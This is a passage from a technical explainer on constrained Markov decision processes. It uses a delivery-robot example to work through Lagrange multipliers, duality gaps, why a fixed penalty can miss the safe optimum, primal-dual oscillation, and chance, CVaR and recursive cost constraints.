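where the dot denotes the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the slack. In the one-weight example, the reward is at a local peak when the cost is 3, so g_r is zero there and a small step gains nothing.

Large networks come closer to the theorem's conditions. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) consider networks that can approximate any policy to within ε, where ε limits the total difference in action probabilities in each state. They prove that the occupancy measures of a policy and its approximation differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). If each step earns at most 1, total reward therefore differs by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 out of a possible 10 when γ =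 0.9, and 10 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker over a longer horizon. The result also concerns only what a network can represent, and training may not find that approximation.

Liu and colleagues enlarge the set of policies by adding an indicator, 0 or 1, which the agent draws at random at the start and remembers until the end. The indicator determines which of two policies the agent follows, so the enlarged set includes mixtures by construction, and there is no need to show that a stationary policy can match them. They prove that, in this set, the safe optimum of any tempting problem has cost exactly b. Their proof mixes π_s with any tempting policy and doesn't require finitely many states or actions. Fan and colleagues' theorem does require this, but the agent needs no memory, because a stationary randomised policy can match any mixture.

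Liu and colleagues also argue that the enlargement is often unnecessary because, in most environments, the attainable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, so some policy in the original set has a cost of exactly b. But that policy need not be the best safe one. In the network with one weight, the pairs form a connected set and one setting has a cost of 5, but it earns less than the setting with a cost of 3.

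### The case for staying below the limit

A safe optimum in the trade-off range has an estimated cost equal to the limit, so it breaks the limit if that estimate is too low. Suppose the robot's planner estimates the shortcut's cost at 8 when it is actually 9. The planned mixture of 60% corridor and 40% shortcut then costs 5.4, above the limit of 5. If the robot took the shortcut on only a third of its deliveries, its true cost would be exactly 5 and its reward would be about 0.27 lower. More generally, if cost estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, a policy whose estimated cost equals the limit breaks it about half the time.

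Disturbed observations have a similar effect. Besides the attack that raises reward, Liu and colleagues study one that chooses disturbances to maximise cost, and they note that a policy already at the limit is vulnerable to it. They also bound the damage. If a disturbance moves each observation by at most ε, a safe policy's expected cost is at most

b + 2LεC_m × [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] × [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

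Here L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, C_m is the largest cost of a single step, and p is the highest chance, from any state, of entering a costly state on the next step. The proof bounds the increase in cost, so a policy whose cost is below the limit by at least that bound stays safe under every disturbance of the permitted size.

For short horizons, the bound can help a designer choose the slack. With Lε = 0.001, C_m = 1, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the increase is at most about 0.19, while the largest possible total cost is 10. With the same disturbance and γ = 0.995, the value Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound is about 143 and the largest possible total cost is 200. Their cost limit was 5, so the bound would not help set the slack there, though it does show that smoother policies are less vulnerable.

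Some methods build in slack from the start. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses pessimistic (deliberately high) cost estimates, so that errors in the learned model use up slack before they cause a violation. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns from recorded data and, under its assumptions, keeps expected cost at least δ − σH below the limit. Here δ is the chosen safety margin, σ is the error allowance per step and H is the number of steps. With σ = 0.01 and H = 1,000, the guarantee provides slack only if δ exceeds 10.

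Fan and colleagues take the opposite view and treat slack as a chance for the agent to collect more reward. Their algorithm pushes cost towards the limit from either side. Its convergence proof assumes exact gradients and an exact value for the policy's cost. In practice the algorithm estimates that cost, and they don't claim that the estimate is unbiased. When an algorithm targets the limit using an uncertain cost estimate, the true cost will sometimes exceed the limit.

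The algorithm also raises cost whenever it is below the limit, whether or not higher cost brings more reward. This is harmful when the limit is above the trade-off range. For example, if the robot has a limit of 9 and a fourth route with reward 5 and cost 12, always taking the shortcut would earn 10 at a cost of 8. If the robot had to reach the limit exactly, it could take the fourth route on a quarter of its deliveries and the shortcut on the rest, but it would earn only 8.75. Before using such a method, a designer should check that π_r breaks the limit.

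How much slack to leave depends on what the limit represents. A small overrun may be acceptable for an average power budget but not for a limit on collisions. If whoever set the limit already included an allowance for error, adding another sacrifices reward for protection that already exists. The slack cannot exceed the feasibility margin.

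## How the best safe reward changes with the cost limit

With a cost limit of 5, the delivery robot's best safe policy earns a reward of 7.6. It would earn 4 with a limit of 2 and 8.4 with a limit of 6. As the limit rises, the best safe reward rises less and less steeply until it reaches the reward of π_r. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the slope of this curve at b, which is the extra reward per unit of additional expected cost allowed.

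An engineer who knows the Lagrange multiplier for the cost limit can subtract the multiplier times the cost from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP. The resulting policy may still not be the safe optimum, because the solver can return a deterministic policy and the safe optimum may require randomisation.

### The linear programme

The shape of the curve comes from occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time that an agent spends in each state taking each action. Written out in full, the definition is

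ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, and at each step it either waits there or leaves for good, with equal probability. If γ is 0.9, the entries are 1/11 for waiting in the hall, 1/11 for leaving it and 9/11 for being outside.

A set of non-negative numbers ρ(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one balance equation for each state s:

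sum over a of ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ × sum over s′ and a′ of ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side adds the share that comes from starting there to the share that comes from arriving there on a later step. The agent never starts outside, so the equation for that state is 9/11 = 0.9 × (1/11 + 9/11).

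*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows how to turn an occupancy measure back into a policy. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in that state. In the hall, this gives 1/11 divided by 2/11, or one half. The formula also works when ρ comes from a policy that depends on the whole history, which is why stationary policies are enough for a CMDP.

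Reward and cost are linear in ρ, so the constrained problem becomes a linear programme:

maximise (1 / (1 − γ)) × sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to (1 / (1 − γ)) × sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b, the balance equations, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0

The robot makes only one choice, so the programme's unknowns are the probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ of taking the detour, the corridor and the shortcut. The programme maximises 2x₁ + 6x₂ + 10x₃ subject to x₁ + 3x₂ + 8x₃ ≤ 5, and its solution is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0.4.

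This formulation needs reward and cost to have the same discount factor, because ρ depends on γ. Szepesvári cites a 2000 theorem by Eugene Feinberg that even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard with m states and 2m − 1 constraints that all have different discount factors.

### From occupancy measures to a polygon

The balance equations and the condition ρ ≥ 0 are linear, so the occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) state in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that the polytope's corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Plotting every policy by its cost and reward projects the polytope onto a plane, which gives a convex polygon.

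The robot's polygon is the triangle with corners at its three routes. In a larger problem, many deterministic policies lie inside the polygon, and only some are corners. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves the corresponding result for any number of discounted rewards, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves it for long-run averages.

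### The shape of the curve

Let F(b) be the highest reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most b. F(b) is undefined when b is below C(π_c), because no policy is safe at that limit.

- F never decreases, because raising the limit keeps every policy that was already safe.
- F is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Suppose π₁ is the safe optimum for a limit b₁, and π₂ for a limit b₂. A mixture with weights w and 1 − w costs at most wb₁ + (1 − w)b₂ and earns wF(b₁) + (1 − w)F(b₂). The best safe reward at that intermediate limit is at least as high.
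- F is piecewise linear, because it follows the upper edge of the polygon from π_c to π_r and is flat from there on.

| Cost limit b | Best safe reward F(b) | Slope | Routes in the safe optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2b | 2 | detour and corridor |
| 3 to 8 | 3.6 + 0.8b | 0.8 | corridor and shortcut |
| 8 or more | 10 | 0 | shortcut |

Lowering the cost limit therefore reduces the best safe reward more when the limit is already low. Going from 5 to 4 reduces the robot's reward by 0.8 units, while going from 3 to 2 reduces it by 2 units. Extrapolating from the slope at one limit can overestimate the best safe reward at higher or lower limits, but never underestimates it. For example, the slope of 0.8 at a limit of 5 predicts a reward of 5.2 at a limit of 2, where the robot can earn only 4.

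The best safe reward is a concave function of the cost limit because the robot can mix routes. If it must always take the same route, its best safe reward rises in steps. The reward is 2 for limits from 1 to just under 3, 6 for limits from 3 to just under 8, and 10 for limits of 8 or more.

### The Lagrange multiplier

The Lagrangian combines reward and cost into a single score:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0

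The agent loses λ for each unit of expected cost above the limit and gains λ for each unit below it. For a fixed λ, maximising this score means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc at each step, because the remaining term, λb, is the same for every policy. Let d(λ) be the maximum score. With a limit of 5, the detour scores 2 + 4λ, the corridor 6 + 2λ and the shortcut 10 − 3λ.

At λ = 0 only reward counts, so the shortcut is best. It remains best until λ reaches 0.8, followed by the corridor from 0.8 to 2 and the detour above 2. As λ rises, the solution therefore moves from π_r (the shortcut) to π_c (the detour).

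Cost can never go up along the way. Suppose π is best at price λ and π′ is best at a higher price λ′. Then

R(π) − λC(π) ≥ R(π′) − λC(π′)  and  R(π′) − λ′C(π′) ≥ R(π) − λ′C(π)

Adding the inequalities and cancelling the rewards leaves (λ′ − λ)(C(π) − C(π′)) ≥ 0, so π′ costs no more than π.

The optimal multiplier is the λ that minimises d(λ). For the robot, d(λ) falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 7.6 at λ = 0.8, then rises. The minimum equals the reward of the safe optimum, and the minimising λ equals the slope of F at 5.

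A picture explains both facts. By the definition of d, every policy satisfies

R(π) ≤ d(λ) + λ (C(π) − b)

The right side is a straight line with slope λ and height d(λ) at cost b, and the whole polygon lies on or below it. Minimising d(λ) tilts and lowers the line until it touches the curve at b. Because the curve is concave and the line never goes below it, the line must have the curve's slope there. For the robot, the inequality is R ≤ 7.6 + 0.8(C − 5), or R ≤ 3.6 + 0.8C, which was used earlier to prove that no mixture can safely earn more than 7.6.

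At a corner of the curve, the line can tilt and still touch the curve at that point, so a range of multipliers is optimal. With a cost limit of 3, for example, every λ from 0.8 to 2 is optimal.

#### How large the multiplier can be

The optimal multiplier satisfies

λ ≤ [R(π_s) − R(π_c)] / ζ

whenever the feasibility margin ζ is positive. The proof takes one line. At the optimal λ, the highest possible score is R(π_s), so the score of π_c cannot exceed it:

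R(π_s) ≥ R(π_c) − λ (C(π_c) − b) = R(π_c) + λζ

For the robot, the bound is (7.6 − 2)/4 = 1.4, and the true multiplier is 0.8. The bound is the average slope of the curve between π_c and the limit. Because the curve is concave, this average is at least as large as the slope at the limit. If the corridor were closed, the curve would be a straight line from the detour to the shortcut, and the bound and the multiplier would both be 8/7.

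An algorithm can use this bound to restrict its search for λ to a finite interval. If R(π_s) is unknown, the algorithm can replace the numerator with the largest possible total reward, which is 1/(1 − γ) when each step earns between 0 and 1. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) similarly caps the sum of its multipliers at 2/φ, where the constant φ takes the place of the margin. A small margin allows a large multiplier, which magnifies any error in the estimated cost.

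When the margin is zero, this bound no longer applies. For the robot, every λ of 2 or more is optimal at a cost limit of 1. In problems with infinitely many actions, an optimal multiplier may not exist. Suppose the best safe reward were √(b − 1), which is infinitely steep at b = 1. At that cost limit, d(λ) would be 1/(4λ), which approaches the true value of zero as λ grows but never reaches it.

### Zero duality gap

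Every λ gives an upper bound on the best safe reward, because a safe policy's score is at least its reward. The duality gap is the smallest of these bounds minus R(π_s). For the robot, it is 7.6 − 7.6 = 0.

With finitely many states and actions, the duality gap is zero whenever a safe policy exists, by the standard duality theorem for linear programmes. Altman extended this to countably many states, under suitable conditions. Paternain and colleagues proved it for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. They use the convexity of the set of occupancy measures to show that the best safe reward is concave in the limits, then deduce from this concavity, by a general theorem, that the gap is zero.

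The result is less obvious than it looks, because total reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities, as the earlier button example showed. The problem is linear only when its variables are occupancy measures.

A problem with zero duality gap can have a reward shortfall of any size. The duality gap is the difference between the best safe reward and a bound on it, whereas the shortfall is the difference between the best safe reward and R(π_r). The robot's shortfall is 2.4. The value of d at λ = 0 is R(π_r), and when the gap is zero, the minimum of d is the best safe reward. The shortfall is then the amount by which d falls between λ = 0 and its minimum.

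The gap can be positive when the agent has fewer policies to choose from. If the robot must always take the same route, d is unchanged, because one of the three routes always attains the maximum score. The smallest bound is still 7.6, but the best safe route gives a reward of 6, so the gap is 1.6.

Neural networks cause a milder version of this problem. For networks that can approximate any policy to within ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss from solving the multiplier problem with the network instead of with all policies. The bound is proportional to ε and grows with the optimal multiplier. They also tested an agent on a grid where it could reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer one over a safe bridge, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they maximised the Lagrangian exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With a single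 policy-gradient step for each λ, it shrank more slowly. When they made the agent treat groups of neighbouring squares as one state, coarser groupings produced larger gaps.

A duality gap can also arise when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must meet their limits under the worst transition model in a given range. It gives an example with a positive gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single model. A policy has a different occupancy measure under each model, so the argument that rules out a gap using a single convex set of occupancy measures no longer applies.

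### Why a fixed penalty can miss the safe optimum

Even though the gap is zero, finding the optimal λ, subtracting λc from the reward and running an ordinary MDP solver may not produce the best safe policy. Szepesvári calls the hope that it will the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the solver may return one even when every deterministic policy is worse than the safe optimum.

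With a penalty of λ = 0.8, the robot's corridor scores 6 − 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 and its shortcut scores 10 − 0.8 × 8 = 3.6. Every mixture of the two also scores 3.6. A solver may therefore return the corridor, which earns 1.6 less than the safe optimum, or the shortcut, which exceeds the limit by 3. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the shortcut is the only best policy when λ is slightly below 0.8, and the corridor is the only best policy when λ is slightly above it.

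The earlier penalty of 1 per unit kept the robot within its limit, but it applied only to expected cost above 5. A penalty in the reward function applies to every unit of cost. The step-by-step reward cannot include a penalty for exceeding the limit in expectation, because the expected cost cannot be determined from a single run.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, but an opponent can exploit any strategy except the uniform one. Similarly, all mixtures of corridor and shortcut are equally good at λ = 0.8, but only the 60/40 mixture gives no reason to change λ.

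Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where a fixed penalty fails more badly. An agent monitors two regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each. It should spend the rest of its time in a base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

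A deterministic policy eventually visits only one of the regions, so it misses one of the requirements completely. Both optimal multipliers are 1, so a step in a region is worth as much as a step in the base. Every policy therefore has the same score, including one that stays in a single region forever.

#### Recovering the mixture

A designer can still solve the problem with an ordinary MDP solver by keeping two policies instead of one. The procedure for the robot follows.

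1. Start with π_c and π_r, here the detour and the shortcut. The line through them has slope (10 − 2)/(8 − 1), or about 1.14.
2. Solve the MDP with this slope as λ. The corridor scores about 2.57, while the detour and the shortcut both score about 0.86.
3. The corridor's cost is below the limit, so it replaces the detour. The line through the corridor and the shortcut has slope 0.8.
4. Solve again with λ = 0.8. No policy scores more than 3.6, so the search is over.
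5. Mix the final two policies so that the cost equals the limit. The weight on the shortcut is (5 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

Denardo and colleagues prove that, with one constraint, the two policies in the mixture can be chosen to agree in all but one state. With several constraints, the policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state.

Under the stationary version of such a mixture, the agent may choose at random every time it visits that state. In *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz also prove that some optimal policy stops randomising after a fixed step. Its action probabilities may change over time before that step, but afterwards it always follows the same deterministic rule. Such a policy may suit a designer who can tolerate a few random choices early in a run but wants predictable behaviour later.

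### Oscillation during training

Many algorithms adjust λ and the policy together. A primal-dual algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, raises λ if the policy's cost is above the limit, and lowers it if the cost is below. The same tie between policies occurs with this method.

Suppose the robot takes its best route for the current λ on each delivery and then changes λ by 0.1 × (cost − 5). Taking the shortcut raises λ by 0.3, and taking the corridor lowers it by 0.2. Once λ is near 0.8, it fluctuates around that value, and the robot keeps switching between routes. To balance these changes, the robot ends up taking the shortcut on 40% of deliveries. Its long-run averages therefore equal those of the safe optimum, although it never follows the safe optimum itself. An engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either the corridor or the shortcut.

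Paternain and colleagues concluded in 2019 that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. Their theorem is about the value of d, which converges to a neighbourhood of the right number. In 2021, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, including Paternain, stated that these methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy. The robot example shows how both statements can be true.

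Most algorithms that update λ and the policy at different speeds change λ slowly and the policy quickly. Szepesvári argues that this makes the policy jump between deterministic extremes, and he proposes changing the policy slowly and λ quickly instead. In his simulation with one state and two actions, only the slower quantity converged. The policy therefore converged when it was the slower one, but it did so slowly and with oscillations. He knew of no complete analysis of this approach.

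Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of the solution. They treat λ as part of the state, train a policy that performs well for every value of λ, and keep updating λ after deployment. They prove that the long-run average of each constrained quantity then meets its limit with probability one, if a strictly safe policy exists and the estimates are unbiased. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size for λ and B bounds how far the constrained quantity can be from its limit on any step. For a robot with fixed route costs, a step size of 0.1 and B = 4, this bound guarantees an average reward of at least 6.8, and the robot reaches 7.6.

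The other remedy is to change the Lagrangian so that it no longer has ties. This gives last-iterate convergence, which means the final policy itself approaches the safe optimum. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the policy, weighted by τ, and a term τλ²/2. The modified problem has exactly one solution for each positive τ. For the robot, the bonus replaces the sudden jump at λ = 0.8 with a gradual shift from the shortcut to the corridor.

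The change also biases the solution, making its expected cost exceed the limit by τλ, or about 0.08 for the robot when τ = 0.1. Kitamura and colleagues therefore reduce τ as training continues. They prove that their algorithm converges to optimal policies with high probability, even when the agent has to learn the transition probabilities. On a simple CMDP it converged, while the baselines oscillated or failed to converge.

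Their guarantee is far too weak to use for planning a training run. Its bound on the number of episodes needed to reach accuracy ε grows as 1/ε⁷, as 1/ζ⁷ and as the 25th power of the episode length. Halving the margin ζ multiplies the bound by 128. Work on better methods continues. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) cites seven earlier papers with guarantees for the final policy and develops a new method from dual descent, which updates λ to minimise d(λ).

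### Can a well-chosen reward replace the constraint?

Szepesvári concludes that CMDPs are "genuinely different from MDPs" and that Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. The hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If it is right, any CMDP can be restated as an ordinary MDP with a suitable reward.

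Under any reward function, the expected total reward of a mixture of policies is a weighted average of the totals of its parts, so a mixture cannot be better than all of them. In the constrained problem, the 60/40 mixture ranks above the corridor because it earns more, and above the shortcut because the shortcut is unsafe. No reward function can produce that ranking, even if the reward depends on the whole history of a run.

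Szepesvári adds that the best constrained policy can depend on where the agent starts. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, always has a policy that is optimal from every starting point. In his example, an agent on the left can stay or move right, and an agent on the right stays there. Moving right earns a reward of 1 but −1 on a second measure, whose expected total must be at least zero. Being on the right earns 1 on both, and only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best policy stays there a third of the time. If that probability is 0.8, it must stay three-quarters of the time, because the agent starts on the right less often and so less often collects the +1 that offsets a move.

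*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly shows that a reward function that stays fixed over time cannot, in general, express a broader class of goals that includes CMDPs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, so that one can ask whether a particular goal meets them.

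Defenders of a single reward can reply that the difference is small in practice. Paternain and colleagues point out that fixed penalties and cost limits produce the same trade-off curve. The best safe policy is always among the best policies for the right penalty, even if other policies tie with it. When the limit falls on a corner of the curve, there may be no tie. For example, with a limit of 3, any penalty strictly between 0.8 and 2 makes the corridor the only best policy. Forbidding a robot to choose routes at random also rules out the mixtures that a penalty cannot select.

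The right penalty depends on the slope of the curve, which depends on the transition probabilities and everything else the agent could do, so the penalty has to change when they do. Suppose a designer sets the penalty at 1, so the robot takes the corridor at a cost of 3. If the shortcut's reward later rises from 10 to 12, the shortcut scores 12 − 8 = 4 against the corridor's 3, and the robot switches to a route that costs 8. With a cost limit of 5 instead of a penalty, the robot would keep the 60/40 mixture, and only the slope would change, from 0.8 to 1.2.

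Whether that switch is a mistake depends on what the cost represents. If each unit of cost is a repair bill worth exactly 1 unit of reward, the robot is right to take the shortcut, and a limit of 5 would lose more reward than it saves in repairs. If each unit is a close pass to a pedestrian, a more valuable delivery doesn't justify allowing more of them.

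## What a bound on expected cost does and does not guarantee

The delivery robot's optimal safe policy takes the shortcut on 40% of deliveries, even though the shortcut costs 8 and the limit is 5. This is allowed because the limit applies to expected cost, so low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones.

A bound on expected cost is a strong guarantee over many runs. If each route costs the same every time, the total cost of 1,000 deliveries will be within about 150 of 5,000 roughly 95% of the time. The bound therefore suits a power budget or a repair bill, where only the total matters.

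The guarantee for a single run is much weaker. If Z is the total cost of one run and costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(Z ≥ a) ≤ b / a

for any level a above the limit b. With a limit of 5, up to 62.5% of runs may cost 8 or more, and up to 1% may cost 500 or more. No better bound follows from the expected cost alone, because a policy that costs 500 on 1% of runs and nothing on the rest has an expected cost of exactly 5.

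### Four other definitions of "safe"

Four common alternatives limit something other than the average of Z. Here ε is a small probability chosen by the designer.

- A chance constraint limits the probability of a run that exceeds the limit: P(Z > b) ≤ ε. Finance calls the equivalent condition a value-at-risk (VaR) constraint.
- A conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) constraint limits the average cost of the worst fraction ε of runs. The formula is min over η of [ η + E[max(Z − η, 0)] / ε ] ≤ b.
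- A trajectory limit applies to every run: P(Z ≤ b) = 1.
- A step-wise or state-wise limit applies throughout a run. It may require c(s, a) ≤ τ at every step, or limit the expected remaining cost from every state the agent can reach.

The reward-maximising policy π_r earns the same reward under every definition of safety, because it ignores cost. The other two reference policies can change. π_c becomes the policy that minimises the quantity the new definition limits, and π_s becomes the highest-reward policy that satisfies that limit.

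Suppose the robot's routes have fixed costs and ε is 2%. In every row below, the robot takes the corridor whenever it doesn't take the shortcut.

| Definition of safe | Shortcut's share of deliveries | Best safe reward | Reward shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 5 | 40% | 7.60 | 2.40 |
| At most 2% of runs cost more than 5 | 2% | 6.08 | 3.92 |
| Worst 2% of runs cost at most 5 on average | 0.8% | 6.03 | 3.97 |
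| Every run costs at most 5 | 0% | 6.00 | 4.00 |

For the CVaR row, let x be the fraction of runs that take the shortcut. If x is below 2%, the worst 2% of runs include all the shortcut runs, and corridor runs make up the rest. Their average cost is 3 + 5x/0.02, which reaches 5 at x = 0.008. With ε = 1, the worst fraction includes every run, so CVaR equals the ordinary expected cost.

A chance constraint can be looser than a limit on expected cost. With ε = 50%, the robot could take the shortcut on half its deliveries, at an expected cost of 5.5, which is above the limit. A chance constraint also doesn't account for how far a run exceeds the limit. If the shortcut cost 8,000 instead of 8, the 2% chance constraint would still allow it on 2% of deliveries, while the CVaR constraint would allow it on about 5 in a million.

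The chance constraint also changes which policies are cost-minimising. The detour, the corridor and all their mixtures tie, because none of them ever incurs a cost above 5. Under the CVaR constraint and the trajectory limit, π_c is still the detour and the feasibility margin is still 4.

Randomising gains nothing under a trajectory limit, because a mixture is safe only if every route in it is safe. If costs are fixed, the robot's best choice is therefore the corridor. But if the corridor's cost of 3 is an average and some deliveries involve six close passes, the corridor breaks the trajectory limit too. If every route can have such a delivery, no policy that makes deliveries is safe.

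### Rewriting a chance constraint as an expected cost

The probability of an event is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A designer can therefore express a chance constraint as an ordinary CMDP constraint by using this indicator as the cost.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) define cost so that the expected total cost is the probability of failure. Their agent must avoid a set of unsafe states, such as those in which a walking robot has fallen over. It incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters the unsafe set, then stays there at no further cost. Its total cost is therefore 1 if it ever fails and 0 if it doesn't, and the limit on expected total cost, δ, is the tolerated probability of failure.

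Discounting changes what this limit means. A failure at step t adds only γᵗ to the discounted cost, so later failures count for less. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as about 0.37, so a limit of 1% would allow a 2.7% chance of failing at that step. Wagener and colleagues account for this effect by defining their chance constraint as a weighted average over different horizons. A designer who wants to limit the probability of ever failing must leave the cost undiscounted.

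To limit the probability that total cost exceeds b, the state must also include the running total, because the constraint now counts 1 on the step that takes this total above b and 0 on every other step. The problem is still a linear programme, but it may have many more states.

Everything said earlier about the three policies then applies to the new cost, which is 1 for the robot's shortcut and 0 for its other routes. The margin is ε, the best safe reward is 6 + 4ε, and the Lagrange multiplier is 4, so each extra percentage point of tolerated probability adds 0.04 to the reward.

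### Tail limits based on the mean and variance

Chance constraints are hard to learn from data when ε is small. With ε = 2%, a batch of 1,000 runs contains only about 20 that show where the tail lies. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the tail directly. They use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a high cost using only the mean μ and the variance σ² of Z:

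P(Z − μ ≥ x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²) for any x > 0

Setting x = b − μ and requiring the right side to be at most ε gives

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (b − μ)², with μ ≤ b

For ε = 2%, this means the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. Any policy that passes also satisfies the CVaR constraint, which implies the chance constraint. The robot could take the shortcut on only about 0.3% of deliveries, for a reward of 6.01.

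The condition also excludes some policies that never exceed the limit. If the robot splits its deliveries evenly between the detour and the corridor, no delivery costs more than 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so seven standard deviations above the mean is 9, and the mixture fails. The detour and the corridor each pass on their own because their costs don't vary. Since mixing two policies that pass can produce one that fails, the linear programme and the mixing arguments used for expected cost no longer apply.

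In return, the Cantelli estimate is more stable. Tangri and Calliess show that, under their assumptions, the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR estimates grows without bound as the tolerated probability shrinks, but the relative variance of the Cantelli estimate does not. This advantage holds only when the share of runs with any cost exceeds the tolerated probability. The mean and variance also become harder to estimate as such runs become rarer.

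They tested their method, Canary, with ε = 2% and 30 training runs in each of three simulated environments. In one, a walking robot had to move quickly on a limited battery. Canary exceeded the battery budget in 0.2% of episodes and earned a reward of 81. A method that used the indicator cost exceeded the budget in 3.0% of episodes and earned 203, and one with no constraint exceeded it in 69.4% and earned 1,321. Canary was the safest method in all three environments, but in each of the other two, 4 of its 30 training runs settled above the 2% threshold.

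The battery results also show that assuming normally distributed costs can be dangerous. The budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost, which would imply about one violation in a billion episodes if costs were normally distributed. The observed rate was about two million times higher. Cantelli's inequality bounds the violation rate at 2.6%, which is loose but valid for any distribution.

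### A plan that looks unsafe halfway

All the definitions so far apply to a policy evaluated from its starting point. A policy that is safe from there can look unsafe when evaluated again after the agent has carried out part of it.

Suppose that, with probability one half, the robot reaches a street where it has no choice to make and there is no reward or cost. Otherwise it reaches a junction with two routes. The careful route has reward 2 and cost 1, and the risky route has reward 10 and cost 8. The limit on expected cost is 4.

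Evaluated from the start, the best policy takes the risky route whenever the robot reaches the junction. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 8 = 4, which meets the limit, and its expected reward is 5. No policy has a higher expected reward, so the reward shortfall is zero. But once the robot is at the junction, the policy's expected cost is 8, twice the limit, even though a lower-cost route is available.

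| Where the limit of 4 applies | Choice at the junction | Reward from the start | Cost from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost from the start | always risky | 5 | 4 |
| Expected cost from the start and from the junction | risky with probability 3/7 | 2.71 | 2 |
| Cost of every run | always careful | 1 | 0.5 |

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover with an expected damage limit of 5 enters a tunnel after a sensor reading that puts its expected damage at 8. The plan is allowed because the opposite reading is equally likely and puts the expected damage at 2, so the average is 5. They point out that the behaviour results from the formulation, not the algorithm, and that requiring a deterministic policy does not prevent it, since the rover's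 risky plan is already deterministic.

Whether the plan is a mistake depends on what harm the cost represents. If cost is battery charge drawn from a shared supply, the runs that reach the street leave charge for the runs that reach the junction, and taking the careful route would waste that charge. If cost is danger to pedestrians near the junction, the runs that reach the street do nothing to protect them.

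#### Bellman's principle

Dynamic programming works for ordinary MDPs because an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it reaches (Bellman's principle). Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a CMDP's only optimal policy can violate this principle.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) give the numbers in Haviv's example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. An agent may spend, in expectation, at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. With probability one half, it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it chooses between action a, which earns $10 a step, and action b, which earns $20 a step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. Choosing b gives an overall average of 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which is above the limit, so the agent must choose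 a. An agent that started at y would choose b, because 10% is within the limit.

At y, the original plan is stricter than a new plan would be, so replanning with the original limit makes Haviv's agent switch to b and break the limit it was meant to obey from the start. At the robot's junction, the original plan is more lenient than a new one, so replanning with the original limit makes the robot give up reward it could have earned safely.

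Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit at each state. If the agent reaches y with probability p and incurs no cost before then, the limit at y becomes

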